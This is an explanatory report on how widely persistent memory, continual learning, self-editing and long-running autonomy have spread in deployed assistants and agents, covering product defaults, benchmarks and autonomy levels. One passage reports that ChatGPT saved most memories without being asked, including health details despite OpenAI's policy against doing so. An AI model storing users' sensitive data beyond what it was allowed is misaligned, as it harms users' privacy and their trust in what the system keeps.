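# How far memory, continual learning, self-editing and long-running autonomy have become standard in deployed AI

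## What are the four properties, and when does one count as standard?

Persistent memory, continual learning, self-editing and long-running autonomy are four properties that developers add to AI systems built on language models. Persistent memory is stored information about users or past work that carries over from one conversation to the next. Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after release. Self-editing is when an agent changes the instructions or code that govern its own later behaviour. Long-running autonomy is work that continues for hours or days without a person directing each step. ChatGPT had none of the four when OpenAI released it in November 2022. Judging how far they have since become standard requires defining "standard" and distinguishing the four properties, which share much of their underlying technology.

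### The plain model call

A language model takes in text and produces text. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers set during training that normally stay fixed after release, and on its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Morph's *AI Agent Memory*, a software vendor's guide, describes language models as "stateless functions". A call doesn't change the weights, so the next call starts from the same place.

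A user who wants an assistant to handle travel bookings might ask a bare model for a flight from Lisbon to Oslo on 3 March. The model would reply with text about airlines that may fly the route, but it can't look up today's fares or buy a ticket. If the user comes back the next day and types "book the second one", the context window contains no list of flights, so the model can't tell which one the user means.

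Chat products hide this by resending the earlier conversation with every new message. The software that does so is part of the harness. *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the word for all the scaffolding around a model, including the loop in which it runs, its tools and its guardrails. In the travel assistant, the harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model outputs the name of a tool and its inputs, such as a fare search for 3 March. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the context window and calls the model again, repeating the process until the model outputs a message to the user instead of a tool call. If the list includes a payment tool, the assistant can buy the ticket. That makes it agentic AI, which pursues a goal through a series of actions it chooses itself, with limited human direction.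 An assistant that listed the flights and left the purchase to the user would be tool AI.

A session is one continuous transcript of messages and tool calls. It can outgrow the context window, and the usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarizes the older part and the harness replaces that part with the summary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* notes that it is hard to tell in advance which details later steps will need. A summary of the Oslo booking might keep the departure time but drop the refund conditions, which the agent would need if the user asked about a refund a week later. Anthropic's hosted agent service therefore stores the full session log outside the context window, and the harness can fetch parts of it again.

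### What each property adds

Persistent memory adds a store that outlasts the session. After the Oslo booking, the harness saves that the user wants an aisle seat, refuses overnight layovers and has a passport that expires in August. When the user opens a new session in May, the harness puts those notes into the context window before the model responds. The model's weights have not changed. Letta, a company that builds memory systems for agents, equates what an agent remembers with what its context window contains at that moment, so a saved note has no effect on the booking if the harness never retrieves it.

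*Agent memory* (Rijo, 2026) defines the term by the same contrast, between storage that lasts across sessions and a context window that resets. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) sets a similar boundary. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), Anthropic excludes three things from agent memory: changes to the weights, whatever a model picks up within a single conversation, and compaction. Compaction means summarising a long conversation in order to continue it, so a chatbot announced with this feature has not necessarily gained persistent memory.

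Continual learning in the strict sense changes the model's weights. The travel company would collect the records of many thousands of bookings, train the model further on them and deploy the new version. If the training worked, the assistant would handle awkward multi-airline fares better, including for users and cities absent from the records. People also use the phrase more loosely, for any system whose results improve with use. Stored notes alone can produce that kind of improvement, but they don't always. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, points out that an agent can solve 95% of its tasks without getting any better at them, and proposes comparing it with an identical agent whose memory the tester wipes between tasks. Lorica also notes that people can inspect, correct and roll back external memory more easily, while updates to the weights may build more general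 skills. For example, a user who no longer wants aisle seats can delete a line in a file, but there is no such line to delete in the weights.

With self-editing, an assistant changes how it works. Suppose it twice books a connection that the user misses because the second flight leaves from another terminal. The assistant then adds a step to its skill file for bookings, a text file of instructions that the harness loads when a task calls for it. The new step is to allow at least two hours when a connection changes terminal, and it applies to every later trip, whoever is travelling. The assistant might also write a small program to check terminals.

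Long-running autonomy lets an assistant work for longer without a person directing it. Suppose the user asks the assistant to watch fares to Oslo for three weeks, buy when the price falls below €200 and rebook if the airline cancels. No single call to a model lasts that long. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains that such an agent is idle most of the time. A timer or an outside event, such as a cancellation notice, starts a run, in which the agent completes the task, saves what happened and stops until the next event. Other agents work continuously, such as one that spends six hours arranging travel for a conference of two hundred people. Both count as long-running autonomy because no one directs the steps in either case.

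### Sorting the cases, and where they overlap

Three of the properties differ in what the system stores. Memory stores facts, self-editing stores changes to instructions or code, and continual learning in the strict sense stores changes to the weights. The fourth, long-running autonomy, concerns how long the system works unsupervised, regardless of what it stores.

The rule has a basis in research on agent design. CoALA, a scheme for describing language agents, divides an agent's know-how between the weights and the code written for it. New facts and new procedures can both do harm, although the developer blog alexop.dev, which draws on CoALA, treats only new procedures as dangerous. Lorica recounts an experiment in which one wrong note about a location kept sending an agent down the wrong path until an offline review caught the error. A better reason for the distinction is that a wrong procedure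 affects more tasks. A bad step in the booking instructions spoils every trip to which it applies, while a false passport date spoils only one traveller's trips.

Real products often keep both kinds of text in one place. Cloudflare, which sells infrastructure for agents, offers a persistent "context memory" that holds an agent's identity and instructions alongside the facts it has learned. In one of Anthropic's experiments, the model Claude Fable 5 played the video game *Pokémon Red* with a folder for notes. 机器之心 reports that the top file contained current goals and plans, along with rules the model had set for its own use of the folder. The goals are memory and the rules are self-editing. Wording can also make the distinction unclear. "The user prefers aisle seats" and "always book aisle seats for this user" have the same effect, and it makes sense to count both as memory because both record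 something about the user without changing how the agent books.

Self-editing can also apply to a system's memory. Anthropic had Claude agents build a memory from a batch of contracts, in the form of linked reference pages. A brief written from those pages covered only 41 of 57 required facts. Anthropic then ran a self-editing loop in which Claude reviewed the failures, rewrote the instructions for building the pages and built them again. According to Lorica, the result covered all 57 facts.

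Long-running autonomy depends on memory. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes long work as a chain of separate sessions, each of which starts with no memory of the one before, so an agent that works for days needs something like a handover note. Memory doesn't depend on long-running autonomy in turn, since a chatbot can store a user's seat preference for years and never act for longer than a few seconds. The essay *Long-running Agents* separates long-running execution, where a process continues for hours or days, from persistent agency, where an agent keeps an identity and preferences beyond any single task, but acknowledges that the meanings blur in practice.

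### From absent to built in

In any one product, each property is at one of four levels of adoption. It is absent if the company does not offer it. It is optional if the user must choose it or pay for it, as when the traveller has to find a setting called "remember my preferences". It is default if it works from the first booking until the user turns it off. It is built in if the product does not work without it. The three-week fare watch, for example, fails unless the assistant keeps its state between runs. A property counts as standard only if it is default or built in for most of the leading products of a kind.

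A well-publicised feature can rank low on this scale. In 2026 Anthropic introduced "dreaming", a process that goes through past sessions and memory stores so that several agents can keep the most important material (SiliconANGLE, 2026). When Anthropic announced it in *New in Claude Managed Agents*, developers had to request access, so dreaming was optional for those Anthropic had approved and absent for everyone else.

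Four claims about a property are easy to confuse: that companies offer it, that it is on by default, that people use it and that it is necessary. Product documents can show that companies offer it. For example, Anthropic's platform documentation lists long-running execution, stateful sessions and scheduled runs among the reasons to choose its agent service. This shows that customers can buy these features, but not how many do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 agent products, has the same limit because it relies on public information and included no experimental tests. A claim about defaults requires checking the settings of a new account and recording the date and subscription plan, because companies change both their settings and their plans.

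Evidence of use must come from logs or from surveys with precise questions. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents. A firm with one abandoned pilot could truthfully give that answer, and the figure does not show whether the agents kept any memory or ran for more than a minute.

Necessity is the hardest of the four to show. It requires comparing the same product with and without the property, as Lorica proposes for memory. A feature isn't necessarily needed just because engineers built it in. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared the limit of its context window, and added context resets to the harness to counter this. Claude Opus 4.5, the next model the engineers tested, did not have this tendency, so the resets were no longer needed.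 Necessity also depends on the purpose. The fare watch needs stored state, but the traveller may be able to replace the fare watch with ten minutes on a search site every few days.

### Five levels of autonomy

Autonomy can be measured by how many hours an agent works unattended or by what role is left to the user. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement, and they name five levels after the user's role. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels, traces such scales back to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment.

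| Level | User's role | What the user can do | The travel assistant at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Direct everything; the agent acts only on request or with approval | Looks up fares when asked; the user plans and books |
| L2 | Collaborator | Edit the plan, share the work, take over at any time | Drafts an itinerary; the user changes it and books the hotel while the agent books flights |
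| L3 | Consultant | Give preferences and feedback, pause the work, ask for changes | Plans and books the trip, asking along the way about times and budget |
| L4 | Approver | Resolve blockers, supply passwords, approve consequential actions | Arranges everything and stops only for a login or the final payment |
| L5 | Observer | Read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch | Arranges and pays for everything |

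Feng and colleagues illustrate the scale with a research request about the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. They keep the model, its tools and the computer it works on the same across all five levels and change only the design of the interaction. At L1 the user runs the searches and the agent offers summaries, while at L5 the agent delivers a finished report with its own data analysis. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which the available tools can limit. For example, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has high autonomy and low agency.

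For the same reason, a longer run doesn't necessarily mean a higher level of autonomy. An L3 agent may work for a week and consult its user every afternoon, while an L5 agent may finish in two minutes. The level can also vary within a product. Staufer and colleagues put ordinary chat at L1 and "deep research" at L3 to L5 in the same product. The same terms can also mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) calls the AI a "consultant" at level 2 and a "collaborator" at level 3, whereas Feng and colleagues use those words for the user, in the opposite order.

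Assigning a level by experiment is less clear-cut than the table suggests. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on a set of tasks without a user and rating it L5 if it passes a chosen threshold. If it fails, testers add approvals, then consultation, and so on until it passes. An agent that stops to ask permission would fail the first round, so the test detects how the agent was designed. But an agent that never asks for help and is bad at the tasks would also fail, so the test partly measures capability, which the levels are meant to exclude.

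Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a deliberate design decision, not an inevitable consequence of greater capability. A stronger claim is that agentic AI is avoidable, meaning that developers could stop at tool AI, leave every action to a person and still provide most of what users need. Developers could still do this if the four properties spread because products without them fail, but they would give up much more than if the properties are mostly optional settings that users leave off.

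## How does persistent memory work, and which products have it on by default?

The harness provides persistent memory, and Rijo divides its work into four steps. It first captures information that the user asked it to keep or that a model picked out. It then stores the text in a file or database and retrieves it when a later task seems to need it. It also maintains the store by replacing outdated entries and condensing those that pile up. Products differ in what they save and how much of it they retrieve.

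### Four designs

The simplest design is a list of saved facts. During a chat, the model calls a tool that adds a short sentence to the list, such as "User is vegetarian", and the harness makes the list available in later chats. ChatGPT's tool for this is called "bio". Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied its records in the histories of 80 regular ChatGPT users, who had requested their data from OpenAI under European data protection law and donated it. They found 2,050 saved memories and searched the users' messages for words such as "remember" and "store", which turned up an explicit request for only 4% of the memories. A word search misses requests phrased in other ways, but 4% is so low that ChatGPT almost certainly saved most of the memories without being asked.

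Dash and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the entries by content, and it labelled 28% of them as containing personal data. About 35% of the participants had health information in their entries, although OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not save such details unless asked. These shares are rough, because GPT-4o's labels matched human annotators' labels only 74% of the time in a sample of 100.

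Lists of facts also handle change badly. Mem0, a memory system for developers, uses one model call to extract possible facts from each exchange. A second call compares them with similar stored entries, then adds, updates or deletes an entry. Zhu and Wu (2026), who built a competing system, argue in *Agent Zero Memory* that an update destroys the old value. If a team moves a launch from May to June, the list will contain only June, and the agent can't report when the date changed or what it was before. Any detail the first call omits as unimportant is also lost for good. Other systems keep the old fact and mark it as no longer valid, but this takes more model calls for every message.

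A second design keeps the past chats themselves and searches them. BGR's *Claude AI Can Now Search And Reference Past Conversations* describes a demonstration in which a user returns from vacation and asks Claude what they had been working on. Claude finds five relevant chats and lists them with a summary so the user can choose one to resume. Many such systems search by meaning as well as by exact words. They turn each piece of text into a series of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search for "holiday" can therefore find a chat about flights to Oslo that never uses the word.

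*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that storing chats as single exchanges, each a user's message with its reply, worked better than storing whole sessions. Reducing the exchanges to isolated facts lost information and lowered overall accuracy, though it helped with questions that draw on several sessions. The best arrangement kept the full exchange and used the extracted facts as extra search terms for finding it, which raised the accuracy of the final answers by 5.4%. Even when the search returned everything relevant, having the model take notes on each item first and giving it the items in a structured format improved accuracy by up to ten percentage points.

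In the third design, a background process writes a profile of the user. According to a guide from Syracuse University, Claude extracts details such as the user's role and preferred formatting after each chat and adds them to a running summary. The profile can include things the user mentioned only in passing. The drawback of keeping any text permanently in the context window is that the model has to read it even when the question doesn't call for it. Zhu and Wu describe Mastra's Observational Memory, which keeps a dated log of all its observations there. On a common test, the log ran to tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process). A rival system that searches its stored memories adds only a few hundred tokens per question.

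Coding agents use a fourth design, storing memory as a folder of text files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads instruction files named CLAUDE.md when it starts. These can apply to one user, one project or a whole organisation. Rijo explains that Claude Code also keeps an "auto memory" folder for each project and loads the folder's index file, MEMORY.md, in every session, up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. The limit is there because notes take up space that the agent could use for code. A programmer can correct the files in any text editor.

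All four designs end by adding stored information to the model's prompt. Suppose a user mentioned in March that she doesn't eat meat, and in June she asks for a restaurant near her hotel. The harness combines the developer's instructions, her profile or list of facts, any excerpts a search found, and her new question into one long text. The model processes this text like any other prompt and suggests vegetarian restaurants.

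### ChatGPT from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI has moved ChatGPT through three of these designs. It began testing a list of saved facts with a small group of users in February 2024, launched it that April and extended it to free accounts in September, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). OpenAI's *Dreaming* later described the weaknesses of these "saved memories". ChatGPT wrote them only during a conversation and needed a strong cue to do so, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. It kept nothing else from the conversation, and the saved memories became outdated.

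On 10 April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past chats, first for Plus and Pro subscribers. Free users received a lighter version in June that provided short-term continuity. The change relied on the first version of what OpenAI calls dreaming, a background process that reads past chats and selects what to keep. OpenAI did not consider dreaming good enough to work alone, so it supplemented the existing list of saved memories. VentureBeat noted at the time that users could see their saved memories on the settings page but not what ChatGPT had gathered from their chat history.

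In May 2026, OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT answers that drew on uploaded files and connected Gmail accounts as well as chats, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*. A new control called "memory sources" showed some of the material used to personalise an answer.

The third system arrived in early June 2026. *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that it went first to Plus and Pro users in the United States, with free users to follow within weeks. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that ChatGPT now writes a prose profile under headings such as work, hobbies and travel, instead of a list of separate facts. The system also updates the profile over time. If an entry says that the user is going to Singapore in July, the system changes it after the trip to say that the user went there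 in July 2026. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for take-out food that is still open tonight. ChatGPT with a stale memory recommends 24-hour restaurants in Singapore, while the new system recommends places near the user's home in California.

OpenAI evaluates ChatGPT's memory against three goals. ChatGPT should carry useful facts forward, so that a question about "my photography setup" gets an answer for the cameras the user owns. It should follow preferences and constraints, such as a vegetarian diet. It should also stay current, which OpenAI tests with prompts whose right answer depends on how much time has passed. *ChatGPT这个“做梦”功能，我希望所有AI都来抄* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, gives the success rates for all three systems.

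| Goal | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories and first dreaming | 2026: new dreaming system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall facts | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Follow preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Stay current | 9.4% | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The saved list failed nine out of ten time-sensitive prompts, as one would expect of notes that nobody revises. The new system still fails one in four. OpenAI built both the product and the tests, so the scores can show that ChatGPT's memory improved but not how it compares with other companies' products. The scores are also for the Plus and Pro versions, which have more memory capacity than the free version.

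Better recall has come with more complicated controls. Users can read a summary of the profile, correct it or switch memory off. But OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the summary leaves out some details, and that choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a subject without deleting anything. To remove a fact completely, a user has to delete it from the summary and the saved memories, delete the chats and files that contain it, and disconnect any app where it appears. Even then, OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Switching memory off leaves past chats in place, so ChatGPT can build new memories from them if the user switches memory back on. A temporary chat never adds to memory, and the user can decide before starting one whether it may draw on existing memories. Users can also go back to the old list where OpenAI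 offers that choice.

### Anthropic's dreaming

Anthropic uses the name "dreaming" for a different feature, which it introduced on 6 May 2026, a month before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's process reads one person's chats to describe that person, while Anthropic's compares the work of many agents. SiliconANGLE quotes Anthropic as saying that the feature picks up recurring mistakes, workflows that agents converge on and shared team preferences, none of which a single agent could detect from its own work.

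For example, ten customer-service agents might each discover that a refund form rejects dates in the European format. No single session would reveal the pattern, but a scheduled review of all ten could find it and write one note for every agent to read. Developers can choose whether dreaming updates the memory automatically or only after they approve the changes. A note about how to fill in a form is more like a procedure than a fact about a user, so Anthropic's version is closer to self-editing than OpenAI's.

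### Which assistants have it switched on

Claude's memory went from optional to on by default in about a year. In August 2025, Anthropic let subscribers to its Max, Team and Enterprise plans search past chats. It then added a generated memory for Pro and Max subscribers, who had to turn on two settings to get the full feature, according to BGR's *Claude Memory Is Now Available To Pro And Max Subscribers*. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) reports that Anthropic extended memory to free users on 2 March 2026, alongside a way to import histories from rival chatbots. Syracuse University's guide, written after that change, lists both settings as on by default.

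In August 2026, Anthropic combined the memory of Claude's chat app with that of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. A preference mentioned in a chat now also affects how the agent carries out tasks. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* also reports that Claude Code's memory stayed separate. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, memory is on by default for Free, Pro and Max accounts, while employees on Team and Enterprise plans must turn it on themselves after an administrator allows it. Memory excludes sensitive topics such as health and politics unless the user opts in.

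The evidence on ChatGPT's default is older. BGR reported in 2025 that saved memories and chat history were both on for new users everywhere except in the European Union and, for chat history, some other European countries. OpenAI's current help page is consistent with this, since it explains how to turn memory off and identifies accounts for healthcare and other regulated workplaces as the ones where the new system is off by default.

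Google's Gemini can store what users tell it about themselves, such as a preference for short answers. A separate feature, Personal Intelligence, lets Gemini look things up in the user's Gmail, Docs, Photos and other Google services, but Google withholds it in some regions. Notebookcheck's *AI that remembers*, a comparison from July 2026, found that the first feature is available only to users aged 18 or over who have a personal account and Google's activity setting turned on. Those conditions don't establish whether the feature is on by default for new accounts, so the safe classification for Gemini is "at least optional".

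| Product and account | Adoption level in late 2026 | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal accounts | Default in most markets | Edit the summary, delete saved memories, switch off, temporary chats |
| ChatGPT, healthcare and regulated workplaces | Optional for the new system | An administrator makes it available and members choose to use it |
| Claude, Free, Pro and Max | Default | View and edit the summary, pause or reset, incognito chats |
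| Claude, Team and Enterprise | Optional | An administrator allows it, then each user turns it on |
| Gemini, adults with personal accounts | At least optional | Saved information in the settings, temporary chats |
| Gemini, work and school accounts | Absent as of July 2026 | None |

Notebookcheck found that deleting a conversation in Claude also removes what Claude's memory derived from it. In ChatGPT, a saved memory remains after the chat that produced it is deleted, so a user who switches between the two products could easily believe that a detail is gone when it isn't.

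Two of the three assistants therefore meet the test for a default feature in personal accounts, but none has memory built in. All three can still answer questions in a mode without memory. The evidence that people use memory is weaker. Dash and colleagues found saved memories in the data of 65 of 80 participants, but they had recruited people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use, so the share among all users may well be lower. Their records also can't show how many of the 65 knew about the memories or would have missed them.

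### What developers get

Developers who call a model directly have to add memory themselves. Anthropic's memory tool, announced in September 2025, gives Claude commands to view, create, edit, rename and delete files in a folder. Claude only outputs the commands, and the developer's software carries them out on the developer's storage. If the developer connects no storage, the next call starts with no memory of the previous one.

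Rijo reports that Anthropic tested the memory tool internally on agents that search for information. Combined with automatic removal of old tool results from the context window, the tool improved performance by 39% over a baseline. Removing old results alone improved it by 29%, so persistent storage accounted for the smaller part of the gain.

Developers can also buy memory as a service. Amazon's service keeps the raw record of a conversation for 30 days by default and uses rules the customer selects to build longer-lasting memories from it. Cloudflare began a private trial of its own service in April 2026, which sorts memories into facts, events, instructions and tasks, and runs five searches at once to find them. Memory is therefore optional for developers, even when they use the same models as assistants that have memory on by default.

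### How well memory works in independent tests

LongMemEval, which Wu and colleagues published in 2024, remains a common benchmark. It consists of 500 questions about long, made-up chat histories between a user and an assistant. The questions test five abilities: recalling a detail, combining information from several sessions, tracking changes to facts, reasoning about dates, and abstaining when the history doesn't contain the answer. The users rarely state the important facts directly. For example, someone who has bought a car might reveal it only by asking about insurance. The standard version has about 115,000 tokens of history per question, and a longer one has about 1.5 million.

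In August 2024, Wu and colleagues tested two commercial products on 97 of the questions, typing much shorter histories into the apps by hand. ChatGPT answered 58% correctly when it ran on GPT-4o and 71% on the smaller GPT-4o mini. Coze, another chat assistant, scored at most 33%. GPT-4o scored 92% with the complete history in its context window, so the memory systems were losing information that the model could have used. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important facts as the chats went on, which is the weakness Zhu and Wu criticise in lists of facts. Coze often failed to save facts the user had mentioned only indirectly.

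By August 2026, Zhu and Wu had reported 95.6% accuracy on LongMemEval for their own system. The system keeps a timeline of events, a map of how people and projects are connected, and a set of curated documents, and searches all three at once. Its accuracy varied by only 3.4 percentage points across eight models, which suggests that it depended more on the memory design than on the choice of model.

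Other recent scores are far lower. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) reports 75.2% for its system and explains much of the disagreement. LongMemEval uses a language model to grade answers, and later researchers have used different graders, simpler instructions and stronger models to write the answers, so their published scores are not comparable. *Fortunate Recall* kept the original grader and rules, so ranking its score alongside theirs would show little about which memory is better.

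The standard version of the test has also become too short to show when memory is needed. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 65.6% with the best memory system and 66.6% with no memory system, when it read the whole history instead. A history of 115,000 tokens fits into the context window of many models, but several years of daily use would not. BEAM, a newer test, therefore extends conversations to 10 million tokens.

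*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) replaces the chats with records of agents at work on websites, including an online shop and an office system. Its 451 questions cover what an experienced colleague would have learned there, such as the steps of a routine task or a recurring fault. Each question comes with up to 115 million tokens of records. Without the records, the best model answered 14% of the questions correctly. A conventional search system reached 48.5%. The best result, 72.5%, came from storing the records as ordinary files and having a coding agent search them, much as Claude Code does with its notes. This method is slow. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, took about three minutes per question without special preparation, and the best system was 32% faster.

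These newer results come from research systems, so they are weak evidence about the current versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. They also mostly measure whether a system can answer questions about the past, which is easier than using that information correctly. An assistant might correctly say that a meeting has moved to Thursday and still book the room for Wednesday. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) introduces MERIT, a test that would count this as a failure because it scores whether an agent's actions reflect the latest information, not what the agent says.

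## Do deployed AI systems keep learning after release?

Whether ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep learning after release depends on whether saved notes count as learning, because their memory features don't change the model's weights. If notes count, ChatGPT and Claude learn from their users by default. Recommender systems and the code editor Cursor are the clearest examples of deployed systems that learn by updating weights. There is no evidence that any leading assistant updates its weights separately for each user.

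### What counts as learning

Neural network researchers have traditionally used "continual learning" to mean updating a model's weights. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses the term the same way in his essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He doubts that notes can pass on a skill. In his analogy, a student tries the saxophone for the first time, writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to the next beginner. None of the students learns to play, even as the notes get longer.

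Letta defines learning more broadly. It describes an agent as the pair (θ, C), its weights and the text in its context window, and counts a lasting improvement to either as learning. It calls changes to C "learning in token space". As evidence, Letta cites models trained only on text from before 1930 that can learn Python, a programming language from 1991, from material in the context window.

That example weakens the saxophone analogy, since text can evidently give a model a new skill. But the model has to reread the text in every session, which takes a lot of computer memory. Patel's essay gives figures for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. The model stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results for each token it reads, so a million tokens would need about 320 gigabytes. Training compressed 15 trillion tokens into weights that hold about 0.075 bits per token, roughly 35 million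 times less than the intermediate results take up. Compression on that scale loses most of the details but keeps general patterns, and Patel thinks months in a job mainly give a person such patterns.

People apply the term to at least four practices:

| Practice | What changes | When | Who benefits | Best documented case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic retraining | Shared weights | With each model release | All users | GitHub Copilot's edit suggestions |
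| Learning from live use | Shared weights | Every few hours | All users | Cursor's Tab and Composer models |
| Training for one customer | A small set of added weights | When the customer orders it | One customer | Gemini models tuned on Google's Vertex AI |
| Learning in text | Notes and instructions | During or after a session | One user or team | Coding agents such as Claude Code |

### Catastrophic forgetting

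A neural network uses the same weights for many skills, so training it on something new can ruin skills it already has. This is called catastrophic forgetting. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and some evidence suggests that larger language models may forget more.

Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied the problem with data from the engineering company Bosch, which introduced 25 product configurations over five years while keeping earlier ones in production. A model that predicts maintenance needs has to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the old ones. Retraining on all past data is often impractical because the machines produce so much of it. In the experiments, methods designed for continual learning cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared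 with alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. This is good evidence that the methods can help in a narrow prediction task, but a language model has far more skills that new training could damage.

A network that never changes forgets nothing and learns nothing. Researchers call the ability to keep old skills stability and the ability to acquire new ones plasticity. Elastic weight consolidation, a method that DeepMind researchers published in 2017, balances the two by adding a penalty to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

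L(w) = L_new(w) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here L_new is the loss on the new task, wᵢ* is the value of a weight after the old task, and Fᵢ measures how much the old task depended on that weight. The developer chooses λ, which sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty for changing a weight is larger the more the old task depended on it.

Suppose a model has two weights, and training on an old task leaves them at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The old task depends heavily on w₁ (F₁ = 10) and hardly at all on w₂ (F₂ = 0.1). The new task needs the weights to add up to 5, so its loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 5)², which starts at 4.

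| Penalty | w₁ | w₂ | Loss on the new task | Harm to the old task, Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 10.1 |
| λ = 2 | 2.02 | 2.80 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| λ = 200 | 2.00 | 1.18 | 3.30 | 0.003 |

Without a penalty, training raises both weights equally and damages the old task. A moderate penalty puts nearly all of the change into w₂, so the model learns the new task with little damage to the old one. A very strong penalty protects the old task but prevents most of the new learning. The method works well here because the old task depends little on w₂. If both tasks depended heavily on both weights, no value of λ would let the model learn the new task without damaging the old one.

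Letta argues that decades of such remedies have not made continual weight updates practical for deployed language models. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. The algorithm resets a few little-used units at a time to preserve a network's plasticity, or ability to keep learning, and addresses forgetting less directly. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

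### Retraining between releases

Most AI companies change a model's weights only between releases. Transformer points out that this also protects the model from malicious users, who could otherwise train it to produce racist answers. When developers retrain, they can mix old material with the new to limit how much the model forgets, and they have time to test the result.

A tutorial by Monash NLP, a university research group, divides this retraining into three types by purpose. Continual pre-training adds facts, languages or subject areas, continual instruction tuning adds tasks, and continual alignment updates the model's preferences and safety behaviour.

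GitHub launched a custom model for edit suggestions in Copilot, its coding assistant, in February 2025 and released several major updates to it within the year. GitHub attributes these to new data pipelines, reinforcement learning and continuous model updates. None of these requires training on records of which suggestions users accepted, so Copilot is stronger evidence of regular retraining than of learning from users.

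### Learning from live use

Recommender systems have learned from live use for years. In a common design, the system stores a short list of numbers for each user and each item, then multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results to predict interest. Suppose the numbers stand for football and cooking. For a user with (0.8, 0.1) and a cooking video with (0.1, 0.9), the score is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.17. If the user then watches several cooking videos, training might raise the user's second number to 0.5 and the score to 0.53. The user's numbers are weights in the strict sense because training sets them, and they belong to one person. Transformer calls social media algorithms "kind of" an example of AI that learns continuously. However, these algorithms learn only what to show, and every click or skipped video provides feedback on that.

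Cursor has applied a similar approach to a language model. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model runs on every keystroke or cursor movement and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain described in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how Cursor trains the model with reinforcement learning, which makes actions that earn a high reward more likely.

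In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept, showing the suggestion earns an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. Training therefore encourages the model to show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. For example, showing a suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, while showing one with a 10% chance earns −0.15. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on possible jumps to other places in the code.

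Copilot had earlier handled poor suggestions with a separate filter. The filter scored each suggestion using 11 signals, such as the programming language and whether the user accepted the previous suggestion, and blocked any that scored below 15%. Cursor instead changed the model's weights so that the model would produce fewer poor suggestions.

This form of training needs data from the current version of the model. After an update, the model makes different suggestions, so reactions to the old ones no longer reliably show how its weights should change. Cursor therefore released each new version to users and collected their reactions before the next update, a cycle of one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the second figure is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only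 about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and programmers benefited mostly from seeing fewer bad suggestions.

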